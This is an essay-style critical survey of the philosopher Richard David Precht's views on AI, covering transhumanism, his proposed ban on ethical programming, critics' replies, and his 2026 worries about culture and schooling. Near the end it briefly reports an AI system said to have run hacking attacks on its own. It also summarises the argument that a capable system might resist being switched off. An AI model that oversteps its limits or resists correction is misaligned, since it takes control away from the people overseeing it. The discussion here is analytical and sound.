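Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Precht traces the appeal of this idea to the way Western thinkers defined human beings for two and a half thousand years, by their reason and in opposition to nature. Now that machines calculate better than people, he argues, this flattering definition has become humiliating, and those who keep it feel that they must improve themselves with drugs, implants or copies of their brains. He proposes that people drop it and see themselves instead as "the Other of artificial intelligence", vulnerable creatures with more in common with animals than with their smartphones.

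This is the most original thought in the book, and it follows naturally from his early work on animals. But it does not refute transhumanism, because people may want to live longer or think faster without feeling humiliated by a computer. Also, if meaning is entirely subjective, as he says, he cannot tell someone who finds it in merging with a machine that they are mistaken.

He is harsher about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the idea famous, hopes that AI will help people make compassionate use of their "cosmic endowment". Precht is shocked that this compassion does not extend to any present-day social or ecological problem. He considers it very unlikely that machines will threaten human existence in the coming decades, and thinks other problems are more urgent than a computer going badly wrong.

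In Bostrom's argument, however, a very capable system does harm without malice, by pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly. The climate crisis is also a reason to worry, but it does not make this harm any less likely.

### The ban on ethical programming

Precht's most concrete demand in the book is a ban on all "ethical programming", which means building moral rules or value judgements into machines so that they decide matters affecting people. He thinks programmers who try to give machines a human-like morality start from completely false assumptions, because human life is not a sequence of calculated steps. In the book's English summary, *Artificial Intelligence and the Meaning of Life*, he adds that morality reflects people's emotional connections to the world. He also holds that letting AI judge people makes society less humane.

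Precht presumably wants to ban the imitation of morality, in which software sorts people by some formula and others treat the result as a moral judgement. If nobody can program morality itself, there would seem to be no need to ban it.

The usual test case is a self-driving car that can no longer avoid a crash. Awad and Rahwan (2019), in *Moralische Maschinen*, describe three versions. The car can hit one passer-by to save several pedestrians, kill its passenger to save one pedestrian, or kill its passenger to save several. They say the programming must include rules for such decisions. Precht's principle forbids such rules, because a rule that picks the victim is a judgement on people.

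If a manufacturer obeys Precht and programs the car only to brake hard and stay in its lane, that rule still settles all three cases. The car hits whoever is in front of it, whether one person or five, and the passenger probably survives. The engineers knew when they wrote the code that they could have made the car swerve. Even a random choice would be a rule, one that gives everybody the same chance. The car has to go somewhere, so its makers cannot avoid the decision by refusing to think about it.

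Taken literally, the ban would rule out self-driving cars wherever they might meet people. Precht could accept this, but if such cars turned out to kill fewer people than human drivers do, he would have to justify the additional deaths under the ban.

A narrower ban would only forbid software from comparing people. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving took roughly this position in 2017. Its ninth rule prohibits sorting victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, according to slides by DINI, a German association for digital information services. The commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of people injured might be acceptable, according to APuZ (2018), a journal of the Federal Agency for Civic Education. In 2021 the German parliament wrote the ban on sorting people by personal characteristics into road traffic law, together with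 the priority of human life, and manufacturers have to build both into their cars. The law therefore uses ethical programming to protect much of what Precht cares about.

Computer scientists had asked for something similar. In *When machines decide*, from the University of Oldenburg, Werner Damm and Martin Fränzle say that developers must program autonomous systems to follow ethical standards. The problem also extends beyond traffic. In *Programmierte Moral*, Misselhorn (2018) asks how insistently a care system should remind a patient to eat, drink and take medicine, and how long it should wait before calling the family when someone has stopped moving. Engineers who choose these settings are also judging when to leave people alone.

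Precht's worry remains, because a driver who swerves has a second to react, while a programmer has time to decide in advance for every car of that model. The programmer's decision is more like making a law, which is a good reason to leave it to parliaments instead of companies. Precht is also right to distrust the belief that ethics is a kind of arithmetic. *Dilemmata der Maschinen*, Tafani's academic criticism of machine ethics, opens with the old warning that a child with a hammer will find that everything needs hitting. Precht's principles lead quite easily to a ban on letting software decide who goes to prison, but not to a ban on all ethical programming.

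### Kirschfeld's criticism

The book spent weeks on the Spiegel bestseller list. In a line that Precht's publisher quotes, the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel called it a clever essay and hoped it would find readers who would use their natural intelligence to see through the hype about AI. Kirschfeld, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, wrote in the magazine Cicero in December 2020 that the book was exciting to read but largely wrong.

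Kirschfeld began with his own subject, cybernetics. Precht had told Der Spiegel that Silicon Valley follows the cybernetic view of the human being as a reflex mechanism, no different from a laboratory rat. Kirschfeld explained that cybernetics is the theory of control. A refrigerator holds its temperature steady by comparing it with a target and correcting the difference, and the pupil of the eye regulates light in much the same way. He wrote that nobody had ever concluded that all human behaviour works like this. That claim goes too far, because some early cyberneticians did hope to explain the whole mind. But the rat and the reflexes belong to behaviourism, a school of psychology, which Precht seems to have confused with cybernetics.

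Kirschfeld also objected to Precht's statement that AI is solely about economic benefit, "turnover and profit", arguing that Precht had discussed only American research and overlooked Cyber Valley, a large research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen. Kirschfeld's examples from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems there included a robot arm that learns table tennis, brain stimulation for patients who have to relearn movements, and tiny swimmers that might carry drugs into cancer cells. Cyber Valley also had an ethics board, with a member from the climate movement Fridays for Future.

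These examples show that "solely" is wrong, but not what drives most AI research, since one publicly funded institute is hardly typical. Kirschfeld made a worse mistake when he wrote that Google, Apple and Facebook belong to information technology and not to AI, because Google owned DeepMind, which had built AlphaGo. Precht was looking at the companies that mattered most, although he should have noticed the researchers nearby.

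The end of the book surprised Kirschfeld most. In the last ten pages, Precht says that there is no objection to using AI to maintain machines in factories, and that its use in medicine is just as welcome. He explains that he had barely mentioned such applications because they "do not touch the question of the meaning of life". This fits the foreword, where he promises a book about something else, but it is still an odd reason, since a patient who learns to move again after a stroke would probably say that this had a lot to do with the meaning of her life.

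### The forecasts in late 2026

Precht believes that meaning is more than happiness and that a program without feelings does not understand. Improvements in machines could not prove these views wrong, but his forecasts are easier to check.

The prediction about jobs looks wrong, at least in its timing. With four years to go until 2030, nowhere near half of all Western jobs have disappeared. About 46 million people in Germany had work in 2025, some two million more than in 2017. Precht and Broy had cited a study from Oxford, but in the best-known one, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated only how many American jobs machines might be able to do, not how many employers would cut. AI can do far more office work now than it could in 2017, so heavy losses may still come.

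Precht also underestimated the technology. In 2020 he wrote that AI researchers had been promising human-level intelligence within a decade since the 1960s and had failed every time, because better pattern recognition does not add up to real intelligence. By late 2026 general-purpose models were writing large programs and proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. Even if he is right that these models understand nothing, it no longer follows that they cannot do hard intellectual work. His confidence that machines will not threaten humanity rested partly on that record of failure, so it now has less support too.

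Precht was right that digital technology would use more energy, but he overestimated the increase. He cited researchers in Dresden who expected the World Wide Web to use as much electricity in 2030 as the whole world did in 2011, roughly 20,000 terawatt-hours. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected data centres to need about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 but about a twentieth of the Dresden figure.

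## Artificial intelligence as a threat to culture (2023 to 2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using a program that could write a school essay or explain Kant. Precht was slow to make this his subject. The German-American Institute in Heidelberg announced a lecture by him for 4 December 2023, titled "AI as a philosophical problem?". In the announcement, the institute listed self-driving cars, care robots, combat drones and automated drug research, but not chatbots. It asked who is responsible for what AI decides and whether people might even lose the meaning of life, which were largely the questions of his 2020 book. Precht cancelled the date, and the institute used almost the same text when it advertised the lecture again.

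Precht also wrote on other subjects, including freedom of opinion in *Angststillstand* (2025), before returning to AI at book length in 2026. By then he was more worried about people no longer doing things themselves than about machines making decisions.

### *Auserzählt?*

In *Auserzählt?*, Precht (2026) asks what remains of culture if machines think faster than people and work more creatively. The title means "Told to the End?", and the subtitle, "How Artificial Intelligence Abolishes Culture", leaves little doubt about his answer. Goldmann published the essay, which runs to 144 small pages, around 14 October 2026. In the blurb, the publisher refers to the machine's "Sofortness", a half-English coinage for getting everything immediately, and says that AI replaces storytelling, understanding and being human itself, as well as work.

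Precht now expects machines to devalue art, education and creative work, which is a problem for his earlier utopia. In 2018 he had welcomed the end of paid work because people with a basic income would have time for more fulfilling things, and these activities are the obvious candidates. People could still write criticism after dinner, as Marx and Engels imagined, but they would know that a program could do it in seconds.

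Precht explained his position twice in November. On 10 November he spoke in Passau, where a Bavarian media company gave him an art award alongside the painter Markus Lüpertz and Katharina Wagner, who runs the Bayreuth Festival. News.at's *Philosoph Precht* (2026) summarises the speech. Six days later the Austrian magazine News published *Richard David Precht über KI*, a long interview by Sichrovsky (2026) with a headline in which Precht predicts that "we" will become completely stupid. Sichrovsky shares much of Precht's alarm about education and hardly contradicts him, so the interview is more useful for learning Precht's views than for judging them.

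### From instant answers to *Entgeistigung*

Precht describes getting an immediate answer to every question as an old human dream. He compares it to Schlaraffenland, the land of plenty in German folklore, where people eventually do nothing but overeat and let themselves go. He told Sichrovsky that if information is always one click away and a machine takes over the thinking, people will very probably forget how to think, just as they have forgotten how to read maps and do sums in their heads.

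The examples are less frightening than the conclusion. Most people who can't read a map still get where they are going, and few miss the skill. Precht's argument is strongest if it is about the judgement people need to know when to trust a machine, for example to notice that satellite navigation is sending them into a river. People who hand over that judgement as well have no obvious way of finding out that it was a mistake.

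In Passau, Precht also argued that people are curious because many questions have no answers, and that curiosity drives them deeper into a subject. He concluded that children who grow up with a source that answers everything will at some point stop developing any real curiosity. This is doubtful as psychology. George Loewenstein, an American economist and psychologist, proposed in 1994 that people become curious when they notice a gap in what they know, which requires knowing something already. On this view, a good answer often leads to another question, as it does with young children. Precht could reply that adults soon stop answering a child's questions, so she has to start thinking for herself, whereas a chatbot will keep answering.

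He also warned of an "illusion of understanding". People who receive information do not necessarily understand it, because understanding requires discussing it with others and consulting different sources. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates makes nearly the same complaint about writing, telling of an Egyptian king who predicts that readers will seem wise without being so. The king was partly right, since hardly anyone now knows long poems by heart, but people also gained a great deal from books. That doesn't settle the matter for AI, because readers of a book still have to follow its reasoning themselves, whereas a chatbot can summarise the book and draw the conclusions for them.

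Precht also says that children no longer have to read music to compose, or learn to paint, because AI does it for them. He says that techniques people developed over thousands of years are becoming optional for the young, mere "push-button stuff", and that this amounts to a total devaluation.

The word "total" goes too far, because a skill can have one value to a buyer and another to the person who has it. AI clearly threatens the first kind of value, and Precht rightly mentions photographers, simultaneous interpreters and web designers. It threatens the second kind less. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet far more people play chess today than did then. Precht himself argued in 2020 that people find meaning in the story they tell about their lives, and an amateur cellist's story does not depend on being better than a machine. The second kind of value is most at risk when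 someone starts learning, because a child who faces years of scales may not yet have the reasons to play that an adult cellist has. Precht says that children already fail to see why they are learning things.

Precht calls the whole process *Entgeistigung*, roughly "loss of mind", meaning that intellectual life dries up when machines do people's thinking. The psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer had already popularised the phrase "digital dementia" in a 2012 book, and Precht told Sichrovsky that this has since grown into a "cultural dementia", in which people forget how to read and understand. The comparison does not work well for individuals, because dementia destroys abilities for good, while someone who is merely out of practice can start again. It works better for a whole society, which can keep these abilities only if each generation teaches the next. If one generation never learns to read difficult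 books, the one after it will have few teachers.

Precht also thinks that as people stop reading and understanding, important conditions for living together democratically disappear. This is the least developed part of his argument. Chatbots cannot have caused the marked decline in German fifteen-year-olds' reading between the PISA tests of 2018 and 2022, because the second test took place before ChatGPT existed. West Germany built a stable democracy in the 1950s, when most adults had left school at about fourteen. Voters need to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, but it is hard to say how much formal learning that takes.

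Other German philosophers see a different danger, or less of one. In *Rüdiger Safranski erklärt, wie wir die KI vermenschlichen*, Schütt (2026) reports on a new book by Rüdiger Safranski, who thinks people approach AI too naively and submissively, and devalue themselves by treating it as human. This would be easier to correct than the problem Precht describes, because people can change how they talk about machines more easily than they can change what machines can do. Markus Gabriel is more hopeful. In *Interview mit Markus Gabriel*, Frank presents Gabriel's view that AI can improve people's moral judgement, though Gabriel also wants limits on the technology. AI might improve their judgement if they asked a chatbot for the best objections to what they were about to do. If they only ask it what to do, Precht's worry seems more realistic.

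### An experiment with chatbots in school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 paper by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, comes close to testing Precht's claim about effort. It reports an experiment on nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey who practised maths with or without a chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but in an exam without it they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had one. They also did not think they had learned less, which is a fairly clear example of Precht's illusion of understanding. Another group used a version that gave hints written with the help of teachers, and did about as well in the exam as those without AI.

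So effort does seem to matter, and Precht is right about the mechanism at least in some classrooms. But the harm depended heavily on how the software worked, and he speaks as if it followed from AI itself. Bastani and her colleagues also measured maths results after a few practice sessions, not curiosity, while Precht is talking about children who have had a chatbot since they learned to read. His claim will take many years to test properly.

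### Schools and computer science degrees

Precht's advice to schools goes further than his evidence supports. When Sichrovsky asked about the Austrian education minister's plan for lessons in AI, Precht called it "illusory nonsense". He said teachers need less than an hour to tell children that they will become so dependent on AI that they stop thinking for themselves. Meanwhile, pupils consult chatbots on hidden phones during toilet breaks in exams, and AI does their homework. He therefore wants all the education ministers of the German-speaking countries to meet and work out how to reinvent school.

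Precht's reason is that schools once offered knowledge children could not get at home, which any phone now provides. He thinks schools should instead teach understanding, preserve children's curiosity and train their judgement, in the spirit of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer who saw education as something people do to themselves in order to mature. Most of this was already in his 2013 book on schools. He had also criticised homework before, but as unfair to poorer children rather than pointless, as he now considers it.

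Precht is probably right that a course on writing prompts would be out of date by the time its textbooks were published. But a school that trains judgement needs material for pupils to practise on, and chatbot answers are an obvious choice. A teacher could ask a class to find the mistake in one, or to defend the opposite view. The Turkish experiment also suggests that it is worth teaching pupils the difference between asking for a hint and asking for the solution, though Precht might object that most fourteen-year-olds will understand the difference and still ask for the solution.

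In the same interview, Sichrovsky asked whether young people should study Egyptology rather than computer science. Precht did not recommend Egyptology, but said he had been telling parents for ten years not to let their children study computer science unless they were absolutely brilliant, because ordinary computer scientists would die out, "as we are seeing right now". He added that Microsoft had just offered a quarter of its staff the chance to leave. Even if that figure is right, many of those people would not be computer scientists.

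Someone who ignored Precht's advice in 2016 and took a degree in computer science would have finished around 2020, just before software companies began hiring heavily, so the advice was wrong for that student for at least several years. His own reasoning also makes such advice difficult to give. If AI can do more and more complex work in every field, as he says, law or accounting is no safer a choice, and a person might as well study what interests them. That is close to what Humboldt wanted, and it is a better argument than the one about Microsoft.

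### Weapons, control and the "debate about ghosts"

Precht spoke about more physical dangers in the summer of 2026. In early July he and Lanz discussed the dark sides of AI on their podcast, according to Express' *„Steile These“*. Later that month he was a guest on *Apokalypse & Filterkaffee*, where the host, Markus Feldenkirchen, brought up an OpenAI system that had got out of control and carried out hacking attacks by itself. Feldenkirchen compared it to a street thug who breaks in and smashes things. According to Express' *„Enormes Gefahrenpotenzial“*, published on 23 July, Precht replied that he had "no Terminator fantasies" and did not fear that an evil AI would become increasingly independent and one day enslave humanity.

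He nevertheless saw enormous potential for danger, and he thought the greatest danger was the rapid loss of culture, which he compared to land turning into steppe. In his view, people would have plenty of information and other people's insights but would no longer connect any experience with them. He then said that nobody knows exactly how AI learns, and that it seems people may at some point be unable to control it.

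AI weapons upset him most. He said he watched "with utmost horror" as everyone talked about building more of them, and he thought countries should outlaw them as they have outlawed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He did not expect a ban until an accident showed countries how dangerous their actions were. In November he told Sichrovsky that armaments are the stupidest investment a state can make.

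The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a poor model for a ban on AI weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. The conventions against biological and chemical weapons are much more widely accepted, though states have broken both. A ban on AI weapons would also be harder to check, because a drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one flown remotely by a human and differ only in its software. Still, a ban on such weapons is the part of Precht's earlier proposal to ban ethical programming that has the most support. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 against weapons that choose and attack people without human control.

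In the November interview, Sichrovsky asked whether AI would physically kill people. Precht called the idea of AI turning maliciously on humans "more of a Gespensterdebatte", a debate about ghosts, but he thought it realistic that AI would take away some of the foundations of social life.

His statements in July and November are consistent, because a technology can escape people's control without hating them, as a chemical plant or a financial market can. Researchers who worry about loss of control say the same, and hardly any of them expect an evil machine. Like Bostrom, they fear a capable system with a badly specified goal, and they add that it might resist correction because being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. Precht agrees with them that nobody fully understands how these systems learn and that people may fail to control them, so he would need to explain why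 such a failure should damage only culture. The hacking incident that Feldenkirchen raised had nothing to do with composing or painting, and nobody needed to assume that the system was malicious.

Precht thinks the heads of AI companies have started to warn of catastrophe because they rightly fear that the AI bubble will burst, not as a publicity stunt. He put yearly investment in AI at 2.6 trillion, without naming a currency, and said that the bubble would burst if development went so fast that people found what they had paid for obsolete on the day the next system came out.

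Others in Germany were also suspicious of the warnings that autumn. In Übermedien's *„Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten“* (2026), the journalist Eva Wolfangel argues that the media keep spreading the AI companies' own narratives and have a weakness for dystopias. Ewald's *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen* (2026) reports that a digital expert on Lanz's talk show of 20 October attacked Bill Gates's warnings and explained why AI companies are now appealing to the state. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?*, the guests, who also included the researcher Hans Uszkoreit and an ethicist, disagreed about the risks.

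Precht's theory may explain why some executives now want a slower pace, but it cannot explain the warnings in general, because they began before the boom. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in early 2015, before the company existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, has raised similar concerns. Neither of them needs to protect a company's share price, and a warning can be true even if it is self-interested.

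The theory is also hard to reconcile with Precht's calm. He predicts an AI bubble because he thinks the technology will improve so quickly that nobody can earn back the money they put into the previous version, whereas other people who talk about a bubble usually mean that the technology will disappoint investors. If AI does improve that quickly, researchers and governments will have very little time to learn how to control each system before a stronger one replaces it.
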